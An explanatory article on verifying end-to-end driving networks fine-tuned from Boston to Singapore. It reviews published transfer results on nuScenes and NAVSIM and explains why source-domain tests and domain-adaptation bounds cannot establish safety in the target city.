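# Verifying a fine-tuned driving network in a new domain

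## What changes when a driving network is fine-tuned for a new place?

An end-to-end driving network is a neural network that turns sensor data, usually camera images, directly into a planned path or into steering and speed commands. Engineers train it on recordings from places where they have plenty of data. To prepare it for a new place, they often fine-tune it, continuing its training on a smaller set of recordings from that place. The source domain is the places, conditions and sensors of the original training and testing, and the target domain is where the adapted network will drive. Fine-tuning usually improves scores in the target domain. However, the engineers' existing test results come from the source domain and from the network as it was before fine-tuning.

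The example throughout is a camera-based network trained in Boston and fine-tuned for Singapore, where traffic keeps left. Researchers can study this pair because one public dataset, *nuScenes* (2019), covers both cities. Caesar, Bankiti and colleagues recorded it with two small electric cars that carried identical sensors, including six cameras that together cover every direction. The dataset holds 1,000 scenes of 20 seconds each. About 55 per cent of the labelled frames come from Boston and the rest from three districts of Singapore.

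### From camera images to a path

*RoCA* (Yasarla, Han and colleagues, 2025) tested the Boston-to-Singapore transfer with two published networks, SparseDrive and VAD, which share a two-part design. A scene encoder converts the camera images into tokens, which are lists of numbers that describe the car itself and the vehicles around it. A motion planner converts the tokens into a path made up of six points on the road ahead, two for each of the next three seconds. Given a command (turn left, turn right or go straight), the planner picks one of a set of typical paths and adds a correction. A controller can then turn the points into steering and throttle.

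The older arrangement is a modular stack, in which separate parts detect objects, predict where they will go, plan, and control the car. Engineers design and test each part against its own objective. End-to-end driving, as *A Survey of End-to-End Driving* (2020) defines it, treats the whole chain as one learning task. When a modular stack with hand-written traffic rules moves to Singapore, someone can find the rule about which side to drive on and change it, and can measure separately whether the detector still finds pedestrians. An end-to-end network has no such line of code to change, because its tendency to keep right is spread over millions of weights.

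That contrast is less sharp than it used to be. *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (Guan, Liu and colleagues, 2026) points out that many current end-to-end systems produce intermediate maps, object lists or candidate paths that an engineer can inspect. But training couples the parts, so it may still be unclear which one caused a failure.

### What fine-tuning does to the weights

A network's behaviour depends on its weights, the numbers that training sets. Call them θ. Fine-tuning starts from θ and takes many small steps, each in the direction that lowers the average error L on the target recordings:

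θ ← θ − η∇L(θ)

where η is the step size. After some thousands of steps, or only a few hundred, the weights have become θ′. Mehraban, Glaser and colleagues (2025), in *Saliency-Guided Domain Adaptation for Left-Hand Driving in Autonomous Steering*, give the usual reason for working this way: labelled target data are scarce, and the network can keep what it learned at the source while it adjusts. They took a steering network trained on American roads and trained it further on 30,000 frames from highways in Queensland, Australia.

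Engineers can let every layer change, or freeze some layers and train the rest. A common choice is to freeze the backbone, the large part that extracts features from images, and train only the planner on top of it. *Zero-Shot Cross-City Generalization in End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (Naeinian, Hamza and colleagues, 2026) compares frozen and trainable backbones, but for adapting a general image network to driving, not for moving a driving network from one city to another. To train fewer weights, engineers can keep all the original ones fixed and add small adapters. In the best-known version, LoRA (low-rank adaptation), a weight matrix W stays fixed and training adjusts only two thin matrices A and B, so the layer uses W + BA. For a 1,000 by 1,000 matrix, which has a million weights, a rank-4 adapter adds 8,000.

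A small change to the weights can cause a large change in driving, so the old test results may no longer hold. *To Route or to Adapt?* (Li, Javanmardi and colleagues, 2026) tested a method that adjusts a trajectory planner while it runs, changing only scale and offset values in certain layers, roughly 0.01 per cent of the model. The average distance between the paths the planner produced for different scenes fell from over 100 metres to about 10, which means it had begun to plan much the same path whatever the scene.

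### Two changes at once

Write f for the old network and f′ for the fine-tuned one. Write P_S for the distribution of driving scenarios in the source domain, that is, which scenarios occur and how often, and P_T for the distribution in the target domain. Strictly, P_T should cover the operational design domain (the stated roads, weather, speeds and traffic for which the makers intend the system) and not everything that can happen in Singapore. The quantity of interest is the failure probability per scenario. For the old network at the source it is

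R_S(f) = Pr(f fails in s), with the scenario s drawn at random from P_S.

Two networks and two domains give four such numbers.

| | Source domain P_S (Boston) | Target domain P_T (Singapore) |
|---|---|---|
| Old network f | R_S(f): the original test | R_T(f): zero-shot transfer, with no adaptation |
| Fine-tuned network f′ | R_S(f′): the old test, run again | R_T(f′): the system that will drive |

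A source test estimates R_S(f). What matters to anyone on a Singapore street is R_T(f′), which shares neither the network nor the distribution with the source test. The gap between them splits into two parts:

R_T(f′) = R_S(f) + [R_T(f) − R_S(f)] + [R_T(f′) − R_T(f)]

The difference R_T(f) − R_S(f) is the effect of moving the old network to a new city. The effect of fine-tuning is R_T(f′) − R_T(f), which is negative if the fine-tuning helps. Both depend on performance in Singapore, so no amount of driving in Boston can measure either. Assumptions about how much the two cities differ can bound the gap in performance between them, but those assumptions need evidence from Singapore.

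Yasarla and colleagues provide figures for the right-hand column, but they use distance from the human driver's path as a proxy for failure. SparseDrive trained in Boston planned paths in Singapore that were on average 0.904 metres from the human driver's path, and ordinary fine-tuning on labelled Singapore data cut this to 0.544 metres. This is good evidence that fine-tuning helped by this measure, but it doesn't show how often either network would fail.

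Rerunning the old Boston tests on f′ takes little work, since the tests already exist, and shows whether the network has kept its earlier skill, but it is a poor guide to performance in the target domain. Li and colleagues fine-tuned their planner on 20 scenes from a new district and measured how far its paths strayed sideways from the axis of the starting lane, both on new maps and at the four original training sites. One recipe used only the new scenes and penalised moving the weights far from their old values. It cut the error on the new maps from 12.4 metres to 4.0, but the errors at the four old sites rose by a combined 38 metres. Another recipe, which mixed old scenes into the training, cut the error on the new maps only to 6.9 metres, while the errors at the old sites rose by a combined 0.9 metres. Repeating the source tests would therefore have ranked the two networks in the wrong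 order for the new district, at least by this crude measure.

### How the target can differ from the source

Domain shift means any difference between P_S and P_T. There are several kinds, and a check that catches one may miss another.

Sometimes only the appearance of a scene changes. A pedestrian steps off the kerb in both cities, but in the new one the buildings, vegetation and road markings behind her look different, or the light is poorer. The car should still brake, but the encoder may no longer recognise the situation.

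Even if the same situations occur in both places, their frequency can differ. Suppose, with invented figures, that a network fails in 1 of 1,000 scenarios on straight roads and in 1 of 50 turns across traffic. If such turns make up 5 per cent of scenarios, the overall failure probability is about 0.2 per cent. If they make up 20 per cent, it is about 0.5 per cent, although neither the network nor the situations have changed. Naeinian and colleagues list traffic density and road layout among the things that differ between cities, and both affect these shares. Caesar and colleagues chose the dataset's scenes by hand for interest, preferring busy junctions, rare objects and risky behaviour, so the proportions in the recordings do not match ordinary driving in either city.

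A change in the correct response is harder to deal with. A right turn in Boston is a tight turn into the near lane, but in Singapore it crosses the oncoming traffic. The command is the same and the junction may look much the same, but the path that was right in Boston is dangerous in Singapore. Local rules and customs can also change the correct response. *Learning to Drive Anywhere* (2023) cites turning on a red light, priority for traffic from the right, and the "Pittsburgh left", where oncoming cars let the first left-turning driver go ahead of them.

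Mehraban and colleagues mirrored American driving images to account for Australia's driving on the left, but the steering network trained on them did worse on Australian highways than the one trained on the originals. They attributed this to signs, lettering and other features that don't make sense when mirrored. Mirroring helped only when the network was then fine-tuned on real Australian data.

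Finally, the sensors may be mounted in a different position. On flat ground, if the base of an obstacle appears 3 degrees below the horizon in the image from a camera 1.5 metres high, the obstacle is about 29 metres away. If the camera is 2 metres high, as it might be on a van, the same position in the image corresponds to about 38 metres. A network trained at the first height will misjudge the distance unless the change is corrected for. Both cars in the Boston–Singapore recordings had the same sensor layout, so success on that pair is not evidence about moving a network to a different vehicle.

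The data needed to detect a change depends on the kind of change. Let x be the camera input and y the correct response. The scenario distribution then factors as P(x, y) = P(x)P(y | x). Changes in appearance or frequency alter P(x), and a large enough set of unlabelled images from Singapore can reveal them. A new traffic rule alters P(y | x) but may not change the images, so detecting it requires examples labelled with the correct response, or at least recordings of competent local driving.

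### Verification, validation and the "validation set"

Verification checks that the network meets a stated specification, while validation checks that the system is fit for its intended use on real roads. Verification can succeed while validation fails. For example, a network could provably satisfy a requirement written for Boston, "keep to the right of the centre line", and be unfit for use in Singapore, where traffic keeps left.

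In machine learning, a "validation set" is a sample of data that the developers hold out from training and use to score the network. Yasarla and colleagues divide the nuScenes samples into about 22,000 for training and 6,000 for validation. Naeinian and colleagues report that the validation part contains 0.42 hours of driving in Boston and 0.40 hours (24 minutes) in Singapore. A good score on so little driving is useful, but it is not validation in the engineering sense.

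### Open-loop and closed-loop tests

The scores on that held-out sample come from open-loop tests. An open-loop test compares the network's plan with recorded driving and never lets the plan move the car. L2 error is the average distance in metres between the planned path and the path the human driver took. With planned points p̂₁ to p̂₆ and recorded points p₁ to p₆, it is

L2 = (1/6) Σ ‖p̂ₖ − pₖ‖.

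The open-loop collision rate is the share of planned paths that would overlap another road user in the recording.

Both numbers depend on details of the scoring. Yasarla and colleagues adopted a common protocol because they found that earlier papers had used different grid sizes and treated faulty frames differently. Even so, they report 0.904 metres for the unadapted SparseDrive in Singapore, while *Coordinating Perception and Planning for Test-Time Adaptation in End-to-End Driving* (2026) reports 1.06 to 1.32 metres for a Boston-trained SparseDrive in the three Singapore districts. Some scores also depend on the city, so *Learning to Drive in New Cities Without Human Demonstrations* (2026) warns against comparing its realism scores directly between cities.

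Open-loop scores treat the human driver's path as the only correct one, so a safe alternative counts as an error. Every test input comes from a position the human driver reached, so the test cannot show whether the network recovers from its own mistakes. Other road users follow the recording regardless of what the network plans. Guan and colleagues add that a network can score well by extrapolating from the car's own speed and motion, while making little use of the cameras.

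In a closed-loop test, in simulation or on a road, the network's actions change what it sees next. If the car drifts slightly to one side, its view becomes slightly unfamiliar, which may cause more drift, and the test can expose this. The label "closed-loop" needs checking because papers can disagree about it. Naeinian and colleagues describe NAVSIM, a benchmark based on real driving logs, as closed-loop, while Guan and colleagues class it as non-reactive because the surrounding traffic does not respond to the car.

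Fine-tuning can lower a planner's open-loop error while making its closed-loop driving worse. Li and colleagues fine-tuned a planner on three cities and tested it on Singapore, using nuPlan, a planning benchmark that offers both kinds of test. The open-loop sideways error fell from 8.64 to 5.60 metres. In the closed-loop simulator, where other traffic reacts, the overall score dropped from 0.858 to 0.598, and the score for staying on the drivable area dropped from 0.97 to 0.76. The training included no Singapore data, so this does not show that fine-tuning on Singapore would do the same harm.

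## How well do driving networks transfer between cities?

Driving networks plan worse in a city missing from their training data, and fine-tuning on that city recovers part of the lost performance. The size of the drop varies widely between networks. Networks trained in Boston have average L2 errors in Singapore ranging from 0.9 metres to almost 6 metres. Most of the studies do not show whether a network scores badly in the new city because it was trained elsewhere or because the city is hard for any network.

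### Boston-trained networks in Singapore

The simplest experiment is to score the same network in both cities. *Coordinating Perception and Planning for Test-Time Adaptation in End-to-End Driving* does this with a SparseDrive network trained only on the Boston recordings.

| Test area | L2 error (m) | Open-loop collision rate (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Boston | 0.61 | 0.01 |
| Queenstown, Singapore | 1.08 | 0.10 |
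| One-North, Singapore | 1.06 | 0.45 |
| Holland Village, Singapore | 1.32 | 0.51 |

L2 error roughly doubles, while the collision rate rises ten- to fiftyfold. The two measures also rank the districts differently. Queenstown and One-North have almost the same L2 error, but the collision rate in One-North is more than four times as high. Whether an error causes a collision depends on what is nearby, so a small error beside a parked car can matter more than a metre of error on an empty road.

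The collision multiples are rough because the Boston rate is rounded and based on very few collisions. Before rounding, the rate could have been anything from 0.005 to 0.015 per cent, which would put the multiple for Holland Village between about 35 and 100. Even by the most cautious estimate, the collision rate rose sixfold in Queenstown, which had the smallest increase.

Yasarla and colleagues tested transfer between Boston and Singapore in both directions. Their Boston-trained SparseDrive had an L2 error of 0.904 metres and a collision rate of 0.174 per cent in Singapore. A Singapore-trained SparseDrive did slightly worse in Boston, with 1.014 metres and 0.241 per cent. VAD did better going from Singapore to Boston (1.157 metres and 0.224 per cent) than from Boston to Singapore (1.245 metres and 0.430 per cent). They give no score for any of these networks in its home city, so the figures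 don't measure how much performance changed with the move.

Naeinian and colleagues found a far larger drop in performance with LAW, a planner that also learns to predict how the scene will change if the car follows its plan. Its standard image backbone, a Swin Transformer, starts from weights learned on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. When trained and tested in Boston, LAW had an L2 error of 0.60 metres and a collision rate of 0.32 per cent. When tested in Singapore, the same network had an error of 5.86 metres and a collision rate of 6.19 per cent. LAW trained in Singapore and tested in Boston had an error of 1.11 metres and a collision rate of 0.62 per cent.

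Whether transfer is harder from Boston to Singapore or from Singapore to Boston probably depends on the network as well as on the two cities. Naeinian and colleagues conclude that Boston to Singapore is consistently harder, and they suggest that training on right-hand traffic leaves a network badly prepared for left-hand traffic. That may be true of LAW, but in Yasarla and colleagues' tests, SparseDrive did slightly worse from Singapore to Boston.

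### How much fine-tuning recovers

Yasarla and colleagues then fine-tuned each network on labelled data from the new city, using the human driver's paths as the correct answers.

| Network and direction | L2 error before and after (m) | Collision rate before and after (%) |
|---|---|---|
| SparseDrive, Boston to Singapore | 0.904 → 0.544 | 0.174 → 0.114 |
| SparseDrive, Singapore to Boston | 1.014 → 0.671 | 0.241 → 0.122 |
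| VAD, Boston to Singapore | 1.245 → 1.193 | 0.430 → 0.263 |
| VAD, Singapore to Boston | 1.157 → 1.105 | 0.224 → 0.190 |

After fine-tuning, SparseDrive's L2 error fell by 40 per cent in Singapore and 34 per cent in Boston, while VAD's fell by only 4 or 5 per cent in either city. Yet VAD's collision rate in Singapore fell by 39 per cent, slightly more than SparseDrive's. The two networks differ in several ways that might explain these results, and the experiment does not isolate any of them. For example, this version of SparseDrive receives the car's own speed and motion as input, and this version of VAD does not.

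The paper mainly proposes a better way of adapting. It adds a module that stores about 7,000 learned reference tokens, each paired with a path that a human drove. For a new scene, the module compares the network's tokens with the stored ones and uses a Gaussian process to infer a path from the closest matches. This statistical method also gives an uncertainty for each prediction. During adaptation, the network learns to match the module's paths, giving more weight to those with low uncertainty. The method can use labels from the new city but doesn't need them.

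With labels, the method brought SparseDrive to 0.492 metres and 0.096 per cent in Singapore, and VAD to 0.946 metres and 0.178 per cent. Without labels, VAD reached 1.025 metres and 0.192 per cent, which is better than ordinary fine-tuning with labels, while SparseDrive reached 0.711 metres and 0.132 per cent, which is worse. A network's performance after fine-tuning therefore depends on the fine-tuning method as well as the data, so a poor result from one method does not mean the network cannot adapt.

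Yasarla and colleagues also fine-tuned the Boston-trained SparseDrive on smaller random samples of the Singapore training data, using 5, 10 and 15 per cent of it (a few hundred to just under 2,000 labelled samples). L2 error fell steadily, to 0.891, 0.839 and 0.823 metres, but the collision rates were 0.198, 0.201 and 0.185 per cent, all higher than the 0.174 per cent before fine-tuning. Differences this small could be chance, and from Singapore to Boston both measures improved even with 5 per cent of the data. Still, an engineer who checked only L2 error would have missed the higher collision rates in Singapore. Using the Gaussian process's uncertainty to choose the samples lowered the collision rate to 0.166 per cent with 15 per cent of the data, slightly below the rate before fine-tuning.

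### A harder city or a worse network?

Suppose a Boston-trained network scores worse in Singapore than in Boston. Singapore may simply be harder to drive in, or its recordings may contain more turns and heavier traffic. To separate this from the cost of transfer, researchers need a control: a network g with the same design, trained on the target and tested there. Using R for the failure probability as before, the drop splits into

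R_T(f) − R_S(f) = [R_T(f) − R_T(g)] + [R_T(g) − R_S(f)].

The first bracket compares two networks in the same city, so it measures how much worse a network performs because it was trained elsewhere. The second compares two networks, each tested in the city where it was trained, so it reflects how hard the cities are and how much training data each has. The same calculation works for L2 error.

Neither the SparseDrive experiment in the three Singapore districts nor Yasarla and colleagues' study includes such a control, but Naeinian and colleagues' study does. Its control, a LAW network trained in Singapore, has an L2 error there of 0.87 metres and a collision rate of 0.58 per cent. The Boston-trained network's error rises by 5.26 metres when it moves to Singapore. Transfer accounts for 4.99 metres of that rise, and the difference between the cities accounts for only 0.27 metres.

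In the other direction, the control makes transfer look worse. The Singapore-trained network's error rises by only 0.24 metres when it moves to Boston, from 0.87 to 1.11. However, a Boston-trained network has an error of only 0.60 metres there, which is 0.51 metres lower. Comparing the Singapore-trained network only with its score at home misses about half of this gap, because Boston is the easier city. The effect is larger for collisions. Naeinian and colleagues divide each network's score in the new city by its score at home, and by that ratio the collision rate rises 7 per cent, from 0.58 per cent to 0.62 per cent. But 0.62 per cent is almost double the Boston-trained network's rate of 0.32 per cent.

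A four-city comparison used NAVSIM, which rolls out each planned path and scores it from 0 to 100. The score is the product of a factor for avoiding at-fault collisions, a factor for staying on the drivable area, and a weighted average of progress, time-to-collision and comfort. The planner was TransFuser, which combines cameras with lidar (laser range-finding), and its image backbone was a ResNet34 pretrained on labelled photographs.

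| Trained on | Las Vegas | Boston | Pittsburgh | Singapore |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Las Vegas | 89.2 | 67.0 | 55.1 | 45.3 |
| Boston | 75.3 | 73.3 | 53.6 | 41.5 |
| Pittsburgh | 68.8 | 55.3 | 52.9 | 43.0 |
| Singapore | 57.9 | 45.5 | 43.4 | 41.0 |
| All four cities | 88.4 | 81.4 | 75.7 | 59.9 |

Every network, whatever its training data, scores highest in Las Vegas and lowest in Singapore. This includes the Singapore-trained network, even though traffic in Las Vegas drives on the other side of the road. The Boston-trained network drops from 73.3 in Boston to 41.5 in Singapore, but the Singapore-trained network scores only 41.0 there. Without a control like this, a reader would attribute much of the difference between cities to poor transfer.

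A weakness of the control is that the Singapore-trained network learned from only 5.8 hours of driving, compared with 12.1 hours for Boston and 72.7 for Las Vegas. It may score badly because it had too little data, not because Singapore is hard. The network trained on all four cities scored 59.9, which shows that better driving was possible. The Singapore test set is also small, at about 1.1 hours.

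Transfer loss also depends on the backbone. With a backbone called MAE, pretrained on photographs without labels and then frozen, the Singapore-trained network scores 54.3 in Singapore and the Boston-trained one scores 42.7, a loss of nearly 12 points, whereas the ResNet34 showed none. Each figure comes from a single training run, so some of these differences may be chance. A stronger control would use equal amounts of data from each city and repeat every training run several times.

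The control also matters for fine-tuning, because without it an engineer can't tell whether a Boston network fine-tuned for Singapore drives as well there as one trained in Singapore from the start. Yasarla and colleagues fine-tuned a network but had no target-trained one to compare it with. Naeinian and colleagues trained a network in the target city but did not fine-tune one on a second city. Comparing results across the two studies would not settle the question, because they used different planners and scoring.

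### Pretraining and zero-shot transfer

Naeinian and colleagues tested whether self-supervised pretraining, which needs no labels, helps a network transfer. They compared three methods. MAE trains a network to fill in hidden parts of an image, I-JEPA trains it to predict the features of hidden parts, and DINOv2 trains it to give matching features to different views of the same image. They pretrained backbones on nuScenes driving images and used versions that others had pretrained on ImageNet.

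Three of the LAW networks had almost identical L2 errors in Boston, between 0.59 and 0.60 metres, but performed very differently in Singapore. The standard network had an L2 error of 5.86 metres and a collision rate of 6.19 per cent. A network with a frozen I-JEPA backbone pretrained on ImageNet had nearly the same L2 error, 5.87 metres, but a collision rate of only 1.76 per cent. The third network used the same backbone but updated it during training, and had an L2 error of 3.61 metres and a collision rate of 5.00 per cent. An engineer could not have used the Boston L2 scores to choose between them.

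The paper's best result comes from a network with a frozen I-JEPA backbone pretrained on nuScenes images. When trained in Boston and tested in Singapore, this network had an L2 error of 0.95 metres and a collision rate of 0.49 per cent, close to what the standard network achieved when trained in Singapore. Naeinian and colleagues report that its error in Singapore was only 1.20 times its error in Boston, and that its collision rate fell to 0.75 times the Boston rate.

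Those ratios should be treated with caution. The paper gives the network's Boston error as 0.79 metres in its main results but 1.38 metres in its appendix, and the higher figure would mean that the network drove better in Singapore than in Boston, where it was trained. The results also depend on the shape of the input image, which is hard to explain. With wide images, the error was 0.95 metres from Boston to Singapore and 3.50 metres from Singapore to Boston, but with square images it was 4.05 and 0.64 metres respectively. This may be due to chance, since each result comes from a single training run. Finally, nuScenes covers both cities, so the backbone had already been trained on images from Singapore unless the pretraining left them out.

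A network can also have a low ratio because it performs poorly everywhere. The error of a LAW network with a DINOv2 backbone from ImageNet rose from 2.38 metres in Boston to 3.50 metres in Singapore, a ratio of 1.47, compared with 9.77 for the standard network. But the same design had an error of 3.69 metres in Singapore even when it was trained there.

A large network that Naeinian and colleagues trained without pretraining further weakens the case for pretraining. Its error was 3.64 metres from Boston to Singapore and 0.68 metres from Singapore to Boston, both lower than the errors of the standard network with ImageNet weights. This is not a clean test, because the architectures differ. On NAVSIM, self-supervised pretraining improved the group's camera-only planner by at most about 4 points, and the gains were smaller and less consistent when the planner also had lidar.

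### Detection and segmentation

Planning scores do not show whether a network still recognises what is around the car. *CityGen* (Qian, Yang and colleagues, 2026) introduced a benchmark that tests recognition separately. Developers train three networks on the Singapore scenes of nuScenes and test them on the Boston scenes. One network detects objects, one does segmentation (marking which areas of the ground are road, lane and so on), and one, UniAD, does planning.

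| Measure in Boston | Trained on Singapore only | With synthetic Boston-style images | Trained on both cities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detection, mean average precision (higher is better) | 10.18 | 13.06 | 16.45 |
| Segmentation overlap (higher is better) | 43.47 | 50.84 | 76.01 |
| Planning L2 error (m) | 1.045 | 0.984 | 0.871 |
| Planning collision rate (%) | 0.442 | 0.350 | 0.373 |

Mean average precision summarises how many objects a detector finds and how many of its detections are correct. In Boston, the Singapore-trained detector scores 38 per cent lower on this measure than the one trained on both cities. In the same comparison, segmentation overlap is 43 per cent lower, while planning error is only 20 per cent higher. These percentages are not strictly comparable because the measures are so different, and the planner is a separate network from the other two. But if perception inside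 the planner suffers as much, most of the damage does not show up in its open-loop scores. One possible reason is that the planner extrapolates from the car's own motion, a shortcut that Guan and colleagues described.

The network trained on both cities is a useful reference, but it is not the control described above, because it was trained on 28,130 samples and the Singapore-trained network on 12,435. The two networks therefore differ in the amount of training data as well as its origin.

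Qian and colleagues' image generator gives some idea of how much of the gap comes from appearance. It takes the lane lines and object boxes from a Singapore scene and generates new camera images in the style of Boston, keeping the road layout and traffic positions the same. The style comes from a vision-language model's descriptions of unlabelled Boston footage. Pretraining on these images raised the detection score by 2.9 points. Using descriptions of Singapore instead raised it by 1.1 points, presumably because extra training images help whatever their style. That leaves 1.8 points of the 6.3-point gap for Boston's appearance. The rest could come from road layout, traffic, the smaller amount of data or features of Boston that the generator failed to reproduce.

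### Weather and sensors

Synthetic weather allows a controlled comparison because only the images change, while the roads and traffic stay the same. *Coordinating Perception and Planning* reports results for recordings with added fog, snow and changes in brightness, all at the highest severity. Before any adaptation, heavy fog raised UniAD's L2 error only from 0.94 to 1.03 metres and its collision rate from 0.29 to 0.32 per cent. Snow raised them further, to 1.18 metres and 0.97 per cent. Another planner, CoIRL-AD, had almost the same L2 error in snow as in clear images (0.64 metres against 0.63), but its collision rate rose from 0.18 to 0.53 per cent. Yasarla and colleagues also found worse planning in dark or blurred images.

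Painted snow changes how a road looks, but not how slippery it is or how people drive. These results therefore measure little besides sensitivity to appearance, and are at best a lower bound on the effect a real change of climate might have.

There is less evidence on transfer to different sensors. In *Geographic Diversity Beats Data Volume for Cross-Domain Generalization*, Jaiswal (2026) trained models on nuPlan, whose recordings come from three American cities and Singapore. He tested them on Argoverse 2 recordings from Miami and Austin, made with a different sensor layout. However, the models receive the tracked positions and speeds of up to 21 road users rather than images, and predict features of what happens next, so most of the difference between sensors is removed before the data reach them.

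A model trained on 63,000 nuPlan scenarios had an average prediction error of 0.273 in the new cities, Miami and Austin. Training on the same number of scenarios drawn from both datasets reduced the error to 0.228. Jaiswal credits geographic diversity, but about three quarters of the mixed sample would have come from Miami and Austin, so the model had trained on the test cities. Diversity may still have helped, because a model trained on 200,000 scenarios from those two cities alone had a higher error, 0.264. However, that model's training became unstable, and Jaiswal ran it only once. Prediction error also doesn't measure how well a car would drive. Each model predicts features that it has learned for itself, so a lower error may partly reflect features that are easier to predict.

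### No closed-loop test in the new city

All the nuScenes planning results above are open-loop, and NAVSIM's traffic does not react to the car. None of these tests would therefore show whether a network drifts towards the wrong side of a Singapore road and then fails to recover.

*Coordinating Perception and Planning* includes a true closed-loop test on Bench2Drive, a simulator benchmark, but it adds heavy noise to the camera images instead of changing the city. SparseDriveV2, a later version of SparseDrive, had a collision on two of ten routes with clean images and on eight of ten with noisy ones. In the open-loop test, the same level of noise raised the original SparseDrive's collision rate from 0.30 to 1.30 per cent. The two tests used different versions of the network, and ten routes is a tiny sample. The closed-loop test also counts whole routes, whereas the open-loop test counts three-second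 plans, of which a single route contains many. An open-loop collision rate of 0.5 per cent in Singapore therefore does not mean one crash in 200 trips, and it cannot be converted into a failure probability per scenario from the published results.

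## Why does source validation not limit target risk?

The losses between Boston and Singapore are averages over ordinary driving. A safety target concerns much rarer events, perhaps one failure in 100,000 or a million scenarios. For failures this rare, source validation (scoring a network on held-out data from the source domain) puts no useful limit on the risk in the target domain, even if the network is unchanged.

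### One rare type of scenario

Suppose, with invented figures, that a network fails in 1 of 100,000 routine scenarios and in 1 of 100 scenarios of one rare type, such as a motorcycle passing between lanes of slow traffic. The rare type makes up 0.01 per cent of scenarios in Boston and 2 per cent in Singapore. The failure probabilities are

R_S(f) = 0.9999 × 0.00001 + 0.0001 × 0.01 ≈ 0.000011

R_T(f) = 0.98 × 0.00001 + 0.02 × 0.01 ≈ 0.00021

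or about 1.1 failures per 100,000 scenarios in Boston and 21 in Singapore. The risk is 19 times higher, although the network handles each type of scenario exactly as well as before.

A test in Boston would probably not reveal the failures in rare scenarios. Of 100,000 scenarios drawn at random, about ten would be of the rare type, with 0.1 expected failures among them, so roughly nine in ten such tests would contain no failure of this kind. If the network failed in 1 of 10 rare scenarios instead of 1 of 100, the Boston total would rise only from 1.1 to 2 per 100,000, a difference that a test of this size can't detect, while the Singapore total would rise from 21 to about 200.

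Source results do limit target risk if someone can cap how much more common each type of scenario is in the target. If no type is more than M times as common in Singapore as in Boston, and the same responses count as failures, then an unchanged network fails at most M times as often:

R_T(f) ≤ M · R_S(f).

In the example M is 200, which gives a limit of about 220 failures per 100,000, ten times the true figure. But the cap has to cover every type of scenario, including those nobody has listed. No cap exists for a type that never occurs in Boston, such as a right turn across oncoming traffic on an ordinary two-way road. Importance weighting, which reweights source results by target frequencies, fails there for the same reason. Fine-tuning also changes the failure rate within each type, so the old rates no longer apply.

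### The bound of Ben-David and colleagues

A well-known theorem limits target error without a list of scenario types. Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, consider a yes-or-no decision, such as whether the car should brake. Let H be the set of all decision rules that a learning method could produce, for example every possible setting of the weights in one network design. For a rule h, write ε_S(h) and ε_T(h) for the shares of source and target inputs on which it gives the wrong answer. Then every rule in H satisfies

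ε_T(h) ≤ ε_S(h) + ½ d_HΔH(S, T) + λ.

The term d_HΔH is the HΔH-divergence, which measures how far apart the domains are from the point of view of the rules in H. Take two rules, h and h′, and find how often they give different answers in each domain. The divergence is twice the largest gap that any pair can produce:

d_HΔH(S, T) = 2 max |Pr_S[h(x) ≠ h′(x)] − Pr_T[h(x) ≠ h′(x)]|.

The divergence between the source and target domains ranges from 0 to 2. Engineers can estimate it from unlabelled images because it depends only on whether two rules agree, not on which is right. The last term, λ, is the lowest joint error, ε_S(h) + ε_T(h), that any single rule h can reach.

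The proof takes three steps. Let h* be the rule that reaches λ.

1. If h is wrong on a target input, then either h* is wrong there too or the two rules disagree. So ε_T(h) is at most ε_T(h*) plus the rate at which h and h* disagree in the target.
2. By the definition of the divergence, that rate is at most ½ d_HΔH higher than the rate at which they disagree in the source.
3. Whenever h and h* disagree on a source input, at least one of them is wrong. Their disagreement in the source is therefore at most ε_S(h) + ε_S(h*).

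Adding these up gives ε_T(h) ≤ ε_S(h) + ½ d_HΔH + ε_S(h*) + ε_T(h*), where the last two terms sum to λ. This bound holds for every rule in H, so it covers a fine-tuned network of the same design, provided that engineers measure the source error after fine-tuning rather than before.

The terms in the bound can be too large to verify a low failure rate. Suppose the requirement is at most one failure per million scenarios. Even if the source error and λ are both zero, a divergence of only 0.01 makes the bound 0.005, or 5,000 failures per million.

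The divergence between two real cities is likely to be close to its maximum of 2. A large network that can tell Boston from Singapore can represent both a rule that always brakes and a rule that brakes only when the image comes from Boston. These rules agree on every Boston image and disagree on every Singapore image, so the divergence is 2, and the theorem guarantees only that the target error is at most 100 per cent.

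Even if the two cities were identical, engineers would have to establish this from samples. The full theorem adds a term for sampling error,

4 √[(2V log(2m) + log(2/δ)) / m],

where m is the number of unlabelled images from each domain, δ is the chance that the guarantee fails, and V is the VC dimension, a measure of how flexible the rules in H are. With V = 1, far simpler than any neural network, and δ = 5 per cent, this term falls to one in a million only with about 10¹⁵ images from each city. A loose bound is no evidence that the network will drive badly in Singapore, but it cannot support a claim that the network is safe there.

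More images would not help estimate λ, because it includes an error rate in the target, which nobody can compute without target labels. *Robust Domain Adaptation* (2020) calls the corresponding term for learned features intractable in practice for the same reason. λ may well be small for Boston and Singapore. Signs, road markings and parked cars usually reveal which side traffic keeps to, so one network could in principle drive correctly in both cities. But if the images at some junctions lack such clues, any network must respond the same way in both cities and will be wrong in one of them.

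Engineers could put an upper limit on λ by training one network on labelled data from both cities and measuring its errors in each. But to show that λ is below one in a million, they would need a labelled Singapore test set large enough to measure the fine-tuned network directly, which would make the bound unnecessary.

### Adapting without target labels

*Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation* (Ben-David, Luu and colleagues, 2010) proved that no method can, in general, use unlabelled images from a new domain such as Singapore to make up for missing labels. The paper examined three assumptions about the two domains: that the divergence is small, that λ is small, and that the correct answer for any given input is the same in both, which is called covariate shift. A small divergence and a small λ together are enough for learning to succeed, as the bound suggests, but covariate shift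 cannot replace either.

One of their constructions uses evenly spaced points on a line. Source data fall only on the odd-numbered points, where the correct output is always 0, and target data fall only on the even-numbered points. The rules in H are thresholds, which output 1 below a cut-off and 0 above it. Two thresholds differ only between their cut-offs, and any such interval contains nearly equal shares of the odd and even points, so the divergence is tiny. Covariate shift holds automatically because no point occurs in both domains.

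But the correct answer on the even points could be 0 everywhere or 1 everywhere, and the learner sees the same data in both cases. Whatever rule it chooses, the rule's error rates in the two cases add up to 1, so in at least one of them the rule is wrong at least half the time. By the general theorem, every learning method, at any sample size, has some target on which its error is at least one half with probability at least one half.

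Camera images resemble these points in that no image from Singapore exactly matches one from Boston. Assuming that identical images call for identical responses therefore does not constrain the correct responses in Singapore. Engineers have to assume that similar images call for similar responses, which can fail when traffic drives on the other side of the road.

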